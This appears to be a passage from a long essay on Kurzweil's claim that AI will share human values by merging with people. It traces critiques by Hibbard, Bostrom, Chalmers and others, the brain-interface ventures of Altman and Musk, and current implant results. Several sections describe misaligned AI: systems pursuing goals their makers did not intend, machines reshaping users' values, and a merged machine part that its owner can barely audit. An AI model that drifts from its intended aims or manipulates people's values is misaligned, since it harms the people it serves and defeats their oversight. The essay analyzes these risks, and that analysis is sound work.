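Other reviewers did mostly discuss whether the forecast was right, though not always for the motive Kurzweil described. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, took Kurzweil's figures on computing seriously but doubted the rest. He noted that his copy of the book took about six weeks to arrive from America, as long as it would have in his great-grandfather's time. He did not discuss what the machines would value. The reviewer in the Wall Street Journal's *Here It Comes* (2005)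 wanted more people to follow Kurzweil's advice on defensive technology before the Singularity arrived. Kurzweil's description of his critics doesn't fit Hibbard, who expected the machines to arrive and objected anyway.

### Two meanings of "human"

Hibbard's question concerns whose values the AI would have. Even if everyone had the same values, we would still need a reason to expect AI to share them. Put briefly, the merger argument looks like this:

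1. AI will be us.
2. We hold our values.
3. So AI will hold our values.

The argument appears valid, but it depends on "us" meaning the same thing in the first two lines. Like "human", "us" can mean descended from people or sharing people's aims. Kurzweil argues at length that AI will be human by descent. But if everything that comes out of our civilization counts as "us", the second line is false, because software that guides a weapon counts as "us" and doesn't hold our values.

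If "us" instead means only minds that share our aims, the second line is true by definition. But the first line then says that AI will share our aims, which is what Kurzweil wanted to conclude, so his argument would be circular. Hibbard doesn't use that word, but asking "which of us?" is a natural way to notice the problem.

Evolution is a good test of whether aims are passed on by descent. Natural selection produced people by favoring traits that led to more surviving descendants. Yet people invented contraception, and many who understand evolution choose to have one child or none. Knowing what process made you and what it favored doesn't make you want the same thing.

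Kurzweil gave a similar example in his November talk. He described a gene that makes the body hold on to every calorie, which helped 30,000 years ago, when the next hunt might fail. "We'd like to change that strategy now," he said. Scientists had turned the gene off in mice, which then ate ravenously, stayed slim and lived 20 percent longer, and drug companies were trying to do something similar for people. This is good news for us, but intelligent machines might also decide that something their makers built into them no longer suited them, and remove it.

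Like Ned's comparison with bacteria, the comparison with evolution is imperfect, because engineers can choose what to pass on. But then the result depends on their choices, not on descent alone. Selection did pass on some wants very effectively. People still like sweet food and love their children because selection built those wants into them.

In November, Kurzweil's examples of copying from the brain were simulations of fifteen regions that process sound and of the cerebellum, where we form skills. An engineer could learn a great deal about hearing and movement from these without giving a machine any concern for people. The whole-brain models he expected by the 2020s would presumably include whatever produces sympathy and guilt. But somebody would still have to choose to put those parts into the machine, and a company that wanted a better engineer or stock trader might leave them out.

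Kurzweil's best reply is that merging starts with a living person, who already has human aims. This argument is much stronger than the appeal to descent. But suppose a woman's artificial parts do nearly all her thinking, and she always agrees with their conclusions. She may agree because they have learned what she wants, or because they have changed what she wants. In both cases there would be no conflict between her and the machine, and someone could truthfully say the machine is her.

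So Kurzweil's conclusion follows only if the merger preserves people's values, and anyone who forecasts such a merger is already forecasting that those values will survive. Someone would have to design the artificial parts to serve the person's aims, which is much the same work that Hibbard and Yudkowsky wanted people to do on AI outside the brain.

### Which comes first?

Even a merger that preserved everyone's values perfectly would protect people only once it had happened. Kurzweil expected strong AI in 2029, and in *Reinventing humanity* he puts the nanobots that expand our minds at around 2030. He expects people to move beyond the basic architecture of the brain only at the end of the 2030s. By his own schedule, machines would match people at about the time the merger began, and years before it had gone very far.

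Kurzweil's forecast that nanotechnology will arrive a few years before strong AI is less reassuring than it sounds, because engineers could have the basic technology for years before they made devices suitable for use in the brain. He also grants that strong AI might solve the remaining design problems in nanotechnology. In that case, an AI that hadn't merged with anyone would be designing the devices that go into our brains.

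Kurzweil also gives reasons to expect the merger to be delayed. In the 2005 book he complains that new health technologies wait five to ten years for approval in the United States, while the software industry is almost completely unregulated. Nanobots in the brain would presumably need medical approval, and an AI program would not. He wants regulators to move faster, but even then they would probably want some trials first.

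Because Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to keep doubling every year, a delay in the merger quickly becomes serious:

5 years late: 2^5 = 32 times as powerful;

10 years late: 2^10 ≈ 1 thousand times as powerful.

These figures probably exaggerate the gap in ability, because Kurzweil expected change to be slow in the 2030s. But the merger argument includes no way to protect people in the meantime, and by 2026 highly capable AI had arrived without the nanobots.

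J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher responding to Kurzweil's article, thought at the time that this might happen. He observed that corporations already ran their businesses with the help of software no manager understood. In Hall (2006), *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, he calls it "a very short step" from there to software that makes better decisions than the managers, at least for the company's profits. He expected AI built this way to lack the safeguards that a prudent builder would want, and thought the Singularity might come even sooner than Kurzweil predicted. Such an AI would come out of human civilization, and the market would have approved every step, but its aim would still be the company's profit.

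### The best defense of Kurzweil

The merger argument isn't circular if we read it as a forecast instead of a proof, though it could still be wrong. On this reading, Kurzweil is predicting that people will build AI in small steps and gradually take it into their bodies and brains, and that it will probably take on their values along the way. "It will be us" is shorthand for that process.

This reading also fits chapter 8, where Kurzweil concedes that the good outcome isn't guaranteed, so a critic who shows this isn't disagreeing with him.

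The defense clears Kurzweil of a simple mistake in logic, but a forecast also needs evidence. His evidence is about how fast technology improves, which tells us little about what goals machines will have. In his November talk he was confident about the price of computing in 2010 but found it hard to say what the next wireless standard would be. Predicting the goals of the first strong AI seems much more like predicting the wireless standard.

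Kurzweil also goes beyond forecasting when he says that this is the best we can do, because he would have to examine the alternatives to support that claim. Hibbard had proposed one in October 2005, and the following May he asked Kurzweil directly whether it would work.

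## 2008 to 2019: would people who merged keep their values?

Kurzweil's best reply to Hibbard would have been that a merger begins with a living person, who already has human aims. Between 2008 and 2019, several philosophers and AI researchers asked what would happen to those aims if people became far more intelligent by enhancing their brains, attaching machines to them or moving into computers.

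One of their main worries was value drift, a gradual, unchosen change in the aims of a mind or a society. Even without machines, someone may take a job only for the money and, twenty years later, sincerely care about the firm's market share. Merging with AI could speed up such changes, and the person who changed would be much more powerful.

### A mind that starts out human

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008), a longtime advocate of friendly AI, granted that enhancing people has an important advantage over building AI. A kind person already has all the complicated moral equipment behind what we would call a friendly decision, while an AI has only what its designers manage to give it.

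Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shows how large this advantage is by considering how hard it would be to write good goals down. Asimov's first law says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. If this means making harm as unlikely as possible, the robot would never act on the other laws, because it could always do something to make harm slightly less likely. Bostrom also asks whether a sadist is harmed when someone stops him from tormenting his victim, and whether animals count. Most people handle such cases well enough without being able to state the rule they are using.

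Bostrom calls the alternative augmentation: starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it superintelligent while ensuring that those motives survive. He thinks augmentation may look more attractive the more we despair of other methods. Kurzweil's merger argument is similar, but he expects the motives to survive, while Bostrom thinks people would have to make sure they do.

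In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), Chalmers calls AI "human-based" if it extends a human being or copies a human brain. He argues that such systems would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from, so they could lead to a world that broadly fits human values. He recommends trying to build human-based AI first and, if that isn't possible, giving AI human-friendly values.

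He does expect some differences. A copy of a person running on a computer would still value self-preservation, and might therefore value such copies more highly than people with bodies do. In this example the copy keeps its basic values and applies an ordinary human motive to a new situation, but biological people could lose out if the two groups' needs conflicted. People with machines in their heads might likewise keep their values but put cheap electricity ahead of clean water because they needed the electricity more.

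Chalmers also admits that human-based AI would inherit the imperfections of human values, but says that we at least understand those well. However, our experience with flaws such as selfishness and jealousy comes from people of roughly our own ability. We have no experience with people a thousand times as intelligent as everyone else, and the record of the rulers who came closest to having that kind of advantage is discouraging.

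### What enhancement could damage

Good initial motives help only if the mind keeps them as it grows. Yudkowsky doubts that human minds would, because the brain did not evolve to be enhanced. Its parts evolved to work within narrow limits, and a change in the balance of neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia. He expects the risk of insanity to increase as enhancements move a brain further from its natural design. He also considers a person enhanced substantially beyond human intelligence a global risk, and wonders whether such a person would be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

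The harm could be much less obvious than insanity. Some patients with Parkinson's disease take drugs that imitate dopamine, one of the brain's signaling chemicals, and a minority of them become compulsive gamblers. They know who they are and can reason well, but they want something they didn't want before. The urge often fades when doctors reduce the dose. Since a drug meant to help people move can change what they care about, an implant meant to improve memory might do so too.

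Bostrom warned in his 2012 paper that enhancement could corrupt a copied mind's values. He adds in *Superintelligence* that human motives would be hard to protect because they are complex and poorly understood, and that an imperfect copy of a brain might preserve someone's intellect but lose part of their personality. Such a loss would be easy to miss, since engineers would presumably test whether the copy could remember, calculate and hold a conversation, and it could pass those tests while caring a little less about other people.

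He even suggests that an AI designed from scratch might be safer in one respect. If it had a clean mathematical design, engineers could perhaps inspect its goals and prove things about them, which nobody can do with a person. But he warns that some neural networks are opaque, and companies have since used them to build their most capable AI. That advantage has mostly not appeared, and the comparison between the two starting points is closer than it seemed in 2014.

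Chalmers points out that good values could also be lost later, when enhanced minds create still more powerful successors. In an emergency, the only way to save the world might be to build a much stronger system immediately, with no time to get its values right. The enhanced minds would then have acted on good motives but built a system that didn't share their values.

### Why build a bird when you can build a 747?

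People can rely on augmentation only if it arrives before AI does. Yudkowsky considers a deliberately extreme case in which researchers scan a brain into a computer neuron by neuron and then improve it. Simulating a brain in full detail takes far more computing power than the brain itself has. The scanning would probably require advanced nanotechnology, which could also give a single desktop computer more power than all living human brains combined. By then researchers would have spent years studying detailed pictures of working neurons, and they would have to understand the mind's main functions very well to improve it. So before they succeeded, somebody would have had more than enough computing power and knowledge to build an AI.

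He compares the project to enlarging a bird until it is as big as a 747, which may be possible but would be harder than building the airplane. At the start of his career he considered working on human enhancement, but he chose AI because he didn't expect enhancement to come in time. He also feared that regulators would not approve the experiments. He admitted that he could be wrong, and said he might change jobs if someone found a method of enhancement that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

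Yudkowsky later put more hope in enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) writes that Yudkowsky now suggests it as a main way, perhaps the main way, to avoid extinction by AI, provided that people first delay the AI. tsvibt also thinks that making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk. Yudkowsky's plan differs from Kurzweil's because its methods include genetic engineering and it aims to have wiser people before anyone builds the machines. It also requires a delay, and Kurzweil thought halting progress was essentially impossible.

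Kurzweil could fairly answer that his nanobots don't require a complete scan, because they would add to a living brain gradually. Bostrom's objections to brain implants apply more directly to this plan. Some are medical. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and one study found that Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. Sick people may accept such risks, but healthy people would need a large benefit. If nanobots could enter through the bloodstream, they might avoid many of these problems.

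They would not avoid his other objection, that there is little to gain from putting the computer inside the head. The human eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specializes in interpreting them. We are limited by how quickly we can understand information, so a faster connection wouldn't help much unless the rest of the brain became faster too. That would take an artificial replacement for nearly the whole brain, which would be an AI. Anyone who had one could skip the surgery, because it would work as well outside the skull.

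Bostrom also does not expect people to pass thoughts directly between brains. Each brain stores ideas differently, depending on its experiences, so a device would have to translate one person's patterns of activity into another's in real time. He thinks such a device would probably need human-level intelligence.

Bostrom does take one experiment on rats seriously. An implant recorded signals in one part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and learned to distinguish the patterns for "left lever" and "right lever". It then passed the correct pattern on to the next area. The device worked when researchers had blocked the natural connection, and it could make the rats better at the task than normal by sending an especially clear signal. But distinguishing two memories is very far from reasoning, and Bostrom asks whether the rats would still have benefited if they had been able to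 use pen and paper.

His argument suggests that AI would become powerful outside people's heads first, and he concludes that augmentation could then no longer be used to give the first superintelligence good motives. The argument doesn't rule out a merger.

Chalmers leaves room for a later merger. He describes four possible outcomes for people in a world with much more intelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, and thinks that to keep up in the long run we would probably have to give up our biological brains entirely. If the machines came first, they might help people make this change because their designers had made them value human enhancement. But the machines would then have to be good to us before the merger, whereas Kurzweil expects them to be good because of the merger.

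By the late 2010s some business leaders were treating the merger as a defense. Axios reports that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said people must merge with machines to overcome the threat from AI, and the Center for Genetics and Society reports that Altman had mused along similar lines in 2017. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, remarks in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, perhaps they have made a mistake somewhere. This is more of a joke than an argument, and it doesn't show that the surgery would fail. But it raises a good question about whether merging is necessary, since engineers who could make a machine safe enough to put in someone's brain could probably also make a safe one that stayed outside.

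### One part in a million

Suppose that people do merge, and that their minds survive the first few years undamaged. By Kurzweil's rule, the machine part of a mind doubles in power every year while the biological part stays the same. Starting from the moment when the two are equal:

after 10 years, the machine part is 2^10 = 1,024 times as powerful, so the biological part is 1 part in 1,025 of the whole;

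after 20 years, it is 2^20 = 1,048,576 times as powerful, so the biological part is about 1 part in a million.

Kurzweil's own dates imply an even faster decline. He expects the biological and machine parts to be equally capable around the 2030s, and the machine part to be billions of times more capable by the 2040s. If the machine part's capability doubled every year, a billionfold lead would take about thirty years.

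Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, in their 2015 survey of responses to the risk from advanced AI, describe an argument by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis that this imbalance makes merging pointless. He argues that the biological part of the hybrid would be so insignificant that the result would hardly differ from a pure machine.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers, because the part of a system that does most of the computing need not set its goals. A phone can perform billions of calculations while its owner decides whether to call her mother. The same is true within the brain. The hypothalamus, which helps control hunger, thirst and body temperature, weighs about 4 grams in a brain of roughly 1,300, yet the hunger it helps produce can lead the rest of the brain to plan dinner.

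The way the parts are connected matters much more. Suppose a woman's machine part judges every plan by what she wants and drops any plan she would object to. Then she sets the goals, however small her share of the computing. If the machine part instead judges plans by some measure of efficiency that an engineer chose, and treats her wishes as one more fact, she doesn't set the goals, even if she is usually satisfied. These two minds could look the same from the outside for years, because efficient plans are often plans she likes.

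Her share of the computing does affect whether she can check the machine part's decisions. Suppose she can review every decision at first, but the number of decisions grows along with the machine part's power. After ten years she can review about one in a thousand, and after twenty about one in a million. If she chose decisions at random, as auditors do, she would soon notice frequent mistakes, but she would probably miss rare ones, even if they came when the stakes were highest.

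Her own wishes might also change, since the machine part would supply most of what she knew and remembered. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that the mass media already spread values that are bad for people, such as an ideal of beauty that few can match. They warn that AI might become better at changing our values than we are at changing its values. They are writing about machines separate from us, but a device in her brain would have far more influence on her values than a magazine.

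Russell thinks something like this may already happen on social media. Companies use software that chooses what to show people so that they click more often. The software can succeed by learning what users like, but also by changing users until their tastes are easier to predict, perhaps by making their political views more extreme. This could happen without the company intending it or the software understanding it. Researchers disagree about how much of it has happened, but it is a clear example of how a system meant only to please people could cause value drift.

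Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is to give people what they want, but which start out unsure what that is and learn from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. This seems like a good design for the machine part of a merged mind too, but it would need a safeguard for the person's wishes, because a machine part that can influence what the person wants can satisfy them by making them want something easier. Chalmers warns in his paper against an AI that fulfills our values by changing them.

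She could test for this by switching off the machine part now and then and asking herself whether she still agreed with its plans. The test would work best in the early years, when she could still manage alone. After twenty years she might not understand the plans without help. In Kurzweil's later forecast the biological part hardly matters, so the test would be of little use.

Even a reliable test for change would not tell her whether the change was bad. Chalmers contrasts David Hume's view, which is close to the orthogonality thesis, with that of Immanuel Kant, who thought that reason itself favors some values over others. If Kant was right, a more intelligent mind might reject its old values because they were mistaken. Chalmers leans toward Hume but isn't certain. Few of us would want to keep every value we had at fifteen. But people might say they now saw things more clearly whether their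 values had improved or been ruined.

Sotala and Yampolskiy think whether people keep their values depends a lot on what they attach to their brains. If an extension worked much the same way as the brain and grew into it gradually, the person might remain roughly human and keep the same values. Programs that worked very differently could change how the original brain operated. Kurzweil hoped to gain most from abilities that brains lack, such as enormous speed and perfect memory, so the most useful additions might also be the riskiest for a person's values.

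The values of merged people could drift even if each person chose carefully. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Bostrom's point that we enjoy humor, love, games, art and friendship because the dispositions behind them helped our ancestors, but that those dispositions may not help our successors. Suppose merged people compete for work, and one of them switches off her fondness for long conversations and gets more done. The others may then have to do the same to keep their jobs. After enough rounds of this, they would all have lost the values they started with, though none of them wanted to.

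Sotala and Yampolskiy classify Kurzweil's advice to spread good values in society as a proposal for integrating AI into society, and they doubt it would be enough. Some machines might never adopt good values in any environment, just as therapy doesn't seem to work well on psychopaths. An AI might also understand our values perfectly and still disagree with them, as people often do with one another's values. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that proposals of this kind require people to already know how to build at least some AIs with good values, which would have to keep the rest in check.

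### Would it still be you?

Kurzweil's claim that AI will be "us" raises the question of whether a person would survive a merger. The philosopher Susan Schneider examines this in *Artificial You* (2019). She imagines a store in 2045, the Center for Mind Design, whose products include a chip for great mathematical ability and another for the meditative states of a Zen master. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), people promote merging as a way to keep up with AI at work and as a path to superintelligence and immortality. A person would have to survive the merger to gain any of these benefits.

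Schneider mainly argues against the view that a person is a pattern, something like the program a brain runs. Kurzweil holds a version of this view. On this view, you could move to a computer as long as your pattern moved too. But a computer could run the same pattern twice, and the two copies would be different people once they began living separate lives. They can't both be you, so having your pattern isn't enough to make something you.

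Someone who holds this view could add that the pattern has to continue without a break in one place, which would rule out copies. Schneider then asks how much an enhancement can change the pattern before the original person is gone. Learning French surely doesn't end anyone's life, but replacing most of someone's memories and ways of thinking might. It is hard to say where the limit lies, and without one a customer can't use the view to work out which enhancements on the menu are safe. Schneider doesn't claim to know the answer, and thinks people should be humble about such questions and careful about what they buy.

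Chalmers considers the same problem and is more hopeful about gradual change. If a machine scanned your brain without harming it and started up a copy, you would naturally say that you were still the one in the body. If doctors instead replaced 1 percent of your brain each month with circuits that did exactly the same job, your brain would be entirely artificial after a hundred months, but it would be strange to say that you had died in any particular month. He concludes that gradual replacement is the safest way to upload.

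Chalmers also discusses whether an upload would be conscious. Some philosophers think that consciousness depends on biology, in which case an upload would have no experiences, and the original person would be gone in the way that matters most to that person. Chalmers thinks it more likely that the right organization is enough for consciousness. For everyone else, this question is less urgent than the one about values, because an upload might keep its promises and look after its neighbors without having experiences, and might fail to do so even if it were fully conscious.

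A person can also survive a change in values. The Parkinson's patient who starts gambling is still the same person, though that is little comfort to the family. So even if Kurzweil is right that merged people will still be us, they may not want what we want now.

Chalmers's example of gradual replacement is reassuring about values as well as survival, but only because each new circuit does exactly what the old tissue did. In Kurzweil's merger, the machine part is supposed to think of things the person never could have, and to double its power every year. Chalmers's hundred months of replacement would produce someone with the same mind in a new material, so we can infer very little from them about someone whose mind is a thousand times larger after ten years.

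## 2017 to 2026: the merger as a safety plan, and AI that came without it

While philosophers asked whether merged people would keep their values, some of the people funding AI research decided to pursue the merger. Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, after weeks of discussing their fear that a few large companies would control AI. By 2017 both were publicly arguing that people should merge with AI. Kurzweil had described the merger as inevitable and said it would make AI safe, but Altman and Musk thought people had to bring it about because AI might otherwise be dangerous.

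### Altman wants one team

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman expects people to build AI more intelligent than themselves unless they destroy themselves first. He argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be the dominant one, so he considers a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He hopes for a single team whose members all care about one another's well-being.

Merging might end a conflict between species, but it wouldn't make merged people care about each other. People already belong to one species and have fought one another throughout history. Altman doesn't explain why merged people would treat each other better.

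Altman also thinks the merge has already begun, and his description of it is surprisingly gloomy. He says phones tell people what to do and when, and social media feeds determine how they feel. He finds it very hard to resist what the algorithms push him to do. He was getting extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to fight it, and in a footnote he writes that he is angry and unhappy more often than before. This is value drift, or something close to it, and it happened without any brain implant. Altman noticed the change because he could remember having an attention span, but he remarks that his friends' young children don't know that this is something to miss.

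Altman writes that people could merge with AI through electrodes or by becoming really close friends with a chatbot. The second option makes his forecast easier to fulfill than Kurzweil's, but a chatbot friend can still have aims that differ from the user's.

A writer in The Nation (2026) compared the essay with Altman's May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The two positions are hard to combine, because if AI remains a tool, it won't compete to be the dominant species, and people don't need to merge with it to be safe.

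### Musk wants a faster connection

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces. In April 2017 he wrote on Twitter that the aspiration was "to avoid AI becoming other", as ZME Science reported. He explained this to the blogger Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017).

Musk argues that people communicate with computers too slowly. A person with a phone types with two thumbs, which move very slowly compared with a computer. He thinks that if people can't exchange information with AI quickly, it will go on without them, and that the more separate it is, the more likely it is to turn on them. In his view, a fast enough connection would solve this because the AI would no longer be separate from the person using it, or as he told Urban, "It would be you."

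Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that AI "will be us". Musk added the condition that people must build the connection in time. He told Urban that he didn't want superintelligence to develop too far before a merged interface existed.

Urban asked himself what it would be like for an AI to be him. People say that they are hungry, not that their limbic system, the part of the brain involved in hunger and fear, is hungry. In the same way, someone with a good enough interface would say "I got it" when the AI solved a problem. Urban reports that this made sense to him one night but stopped making sense the next day, while he was trying to explain it to a friend.

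The comparison explains how an AI's suggestions could feel like your own thoughts, but a part of you can feel like you and still work against what you want. Urban also describes the limbic system making someone eat a ninth piece of candy in a row, to the horror of the rest of the brain.

A faster connection doesn't seem to settle the matter either. An AI's goals depend on how its makers trained it, and the connection wouldn't change them. If the goals were bad, the connection would show the AI more of what its user was thinking and, if it ran in both directions, give it more ways to influence those thoughts. Urban mentions a hacker who changes someone's vote without the person finding out.

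Musk's second argument is better. He wants "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" to make decisions together, so that no single person or machine can dominate. One Superman with a bad character would be a disaster, he says, but a planet full of Supermen would keep one another in check. In a later interview with Axios, he called this a "democratization of intelligence". Whether it would work depends on people getting the connection at about the same time and having AIs of similar strength. Hibbard's question, "which of us?", applies here too. When Urban doubted that an interface would be enough, Musk conceded that it wouldn't solve every problem but thought it was a step in the right direction.

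Musk has repeated the argument ever since. In 2019 Axios reported, in *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI*, that he considered brain interfaces the best defense against a future in which AI suddenly surpasses people. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). He told the jury that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had once called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life-forms of the future. On Kurzweil's view, the distinction between humans and digital life-forms would soon disappear.

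### A quarter of a billion dollars for Merge Labs

Altman's own company in the field, Merge Labs, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI is an investor. Altman is one of six co-founders and takes part in a personal capacity, according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026).

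Neuralink's surgeons put electrodes next to individual neurons, which gives clear signals from a few millimeters of tissue but can scar it. Merge Labs wants to read much more of the brain with ultrasound, which travels through many centimeters of tissue. The signal would be weaker, so the company hopes to get proteins into neurons that make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. The founders wouldn't say how the proteins would get there, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Its reporter guessed they would use gene therapy, but noted that no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, said the work would probably take many years.

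The founders' public reasons have little to do with safety. Blania told Core Memory that a brain device is as important as human-level AI because it would make AI "meaningful to us". OpenAI writes about giving people a natural way to interact with AI. Altman's essay presented the merge as a way to prevent a conflict between two species, but the announcements from the founders' company read more like plans for a better input device.

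### Kurzweil adds alignment to the argument

In the spring of 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Kurzweil declined to sign. He wrote that the criterion was too vague, that those who paused would fall behind those who didn't, and that medicine and education would lose too much. He had objected to Joy's call for relinquishment on similar grounds in 2000.

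His next book, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024), keeps his earlier dates of 2029 for strong AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He writes that during the 2030s, nanobots will connect the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud.

A chapter called "Peril" covers nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, nanobots and AI, much like chapter 8 of the 2005 book. But Kurzweil now explains how AI might go wrong, which he had hardly done before, and distinguishes three problems.

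The first is misuse, in which AI does what its operators want and they want to hurt people.

He calls the second outer misalignment, which happens when the programmers give the AI a goal that doesn't match what they want. His example is a team that wants to cure cancer and asks an AI for a virus that kills every cell with a certain mutation. The AI designs a virus that does this, but the programmers didn't know that many healthy cells have the same mutation, so the virus kills the patients.

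Inner misalignment is harder to spot, because the goal is fine but the AI learns the wrong way to reach it. Suppose a laboratory stored its cancer samples longer than its healthy ones before analyzing them. An AI learning to tell them apart might learn to detect the small genetic changes that storage causes. It would score well on the laboratory's samples, but a virus designed from what it had learned would kill healthy people.

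Kurzweil then describes some technical work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In one method, two AIs debate in front of a human judge and point out the flaws in each other's case, so that the judge can settle questions too hard to examine alone. In another, called iterated amplification, people use a weak AI to help them train a somewhat stronger one with the right aims, then use that one to help train the next. In a third, imitative generalization, the AI copies how people draw conclusions, so that it handles unfamiliar situations more as they would. He thinks alignment will be very hard, but that AI can help people do it.

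This is a change from 2005, when Kurzweil thought any technical safeguard would fail against a greater intelligence. Iterated amplification is meant to avoid that problem by making each checker only a little weaker than the system it checks.

It has a weakness of its own, because mistakes can accumulate from one step to the next. Suppose each system has a 95 percent chance of passing good aims on to its successor:

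0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, so after ten steps the chance that the aims have survived is about 60 percent.

The 95 percent figure is invented, and people might catch and repair some of the failures. But a method that works well once may not be good enough for a long chain.

Kurzweil repeats the merger argument in the same chapter, with a slight hedge. He writes that AI is growing out of our economic infrastructure and will reflect our values because in an important sense it will be us. He doesn't specify which sense, and Hibbard's objection depended on that. He also repeats his advice that the best protection is to improve human governance and institutions, and now puts it first. He wants AI's powers spread widely, so that their effects represent the values of humanity as a whole.

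The book gives two different reasons to expect AI to be benevolent. If AI will hold our values because it will be us, people shouldn't need debating machines to give it good aims. The two are compatible if alignment is meant to protect people until the merger, though Kurzweil never quite says so. But then the merger argument doesn't explain why AI will be good in the years when it is most likely to be separate from us.

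Kurzweil remains optimistic in interviews. He told the *Guardian* in June 2024 that the major companies were putting more effort into making AI safe and aligned than into new advances. He offered no figures, and the amounts those companies were spending on larger computers make the claim hard to believe. In a lecture at MIT in 2025, he repeated his forecast of nanobots in the brain and compared the result to having a phone inside your head.

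In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a small Palo Alto company that hopes to achieve the merger sooner and without surgery. A user would inhale charged nanoparticles, like a nasal spray, and a cap with magnetic coils would then use them to read or stimulate neurons. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). The company was experimenting on mice, and its mock-up of the cap didn't work yet.

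Kurzweil complained that smartphones slow down our access to the power of AI. But a phone in the brain would still connect to the same AI, which some company had trained and could change.

### A few dozen implants

The first person to receive a Neuralink implant was Noland Arbaugh, who lost the use of his arms and legs in a swimming accident. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads with electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor, play chess and send messages by thinking. In *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, Vance calls him the closest thing we have to a cyborg, and Arbaugh loved the idea of becoming one.

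Two years later Neuralink had 21 recipients, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In a 2024 review of trials since the 1990s, Patrick-Krueger and colleagues had counted 67 people with implanted interfaces across all research groups. Other companies have added more since, but the world total is probably still in the low hundreds at most, compared with more than a billion people who use AI through a screen. Nearly all the people with implants are patients who can't move or speak.

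Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, reported in October that Neuralink's fastest user moved a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, a measure that combines the speed and accuracy of choosing targets. Tesla North gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the usual range for someone with a mouse. That is a wonderful result for a person who can't move, but anyone else would need brain surgery to control a cursor only slightly better than they can with a mouse.

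Speech is faster. In the same month Neuralink announced that a patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyzes the body, had reached 75 words per minute in the first week after surgery. The software chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8 percent of its choices wrong. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that the company didn't say whether 75 was a peak or an average, or whether it had given the patient the sentences in advance. University teams had already reached similar speeds in 2023, when researchers at Stanford reached 62 words per minute with 23.8 percent of the words wrong and a team in San Francisco reached 78.

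The most impressive case may be a man with ALS who used an implant from the University of California, Davis, at home for 19 months and more than 3,800 hours, producing over 180,000 sentences. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he works full time with it and needs no researchers in the room.

A rough ceiling on how much information Neuralink's speech implant carries is easy to work out. Choosing one word out of 125,000 takes at most about 17 bits:

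75 words × 17 bits ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 21 bits per second.

The true figure is much lower, because English words are partly predictable from the words before them. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second for a rival device, but the company devised the benchmark, so the number isn't directly comparable with the others.

The number of neurons these devices reach matters more for Kurzweil's forecast. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) puts the share of the brain that a thousand electrodes can capture at no more than 0.001 percent. Aleph is developing a competing method and has a reason to make electrodes look bad, but even a figure ten times higher would be tiny. To get from there to the whole brain:

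100 ÷ 0.001 = 100,000, which is about 17 doublings.

If the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubled every year, as Kurzweil expects of information technology, this would take until the early 2040s, in time for his Singularity. But Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number had doubled only about every seven years. At that rate it would take almost 120 years. A new method such as ultrasound could speed this up, and Kurzweil expects new methods to keep coming, but so far brain recording has not improved as fast as computing.

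The implants also do something quite different from what Kurzweil forecast. They detect what a person is trying to do with a hand or a mouth. No device yet adds reasoning or gives a healthy person a larger memory.

Brain implants do use some AI, and it is the best evidence so far for the merger argument. The electrodes pick up a noisy signal, and software has to infer what the person meant. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings so that its software would stay accurate for longer, and some users now need ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. It is also testing a mode in which the cursor jumps straight to the target the software predicts the user wants. If the prediction is wrong, the user can see this and object. In this case, a person has successfully joined with a machine that has learned to serve her wishes.

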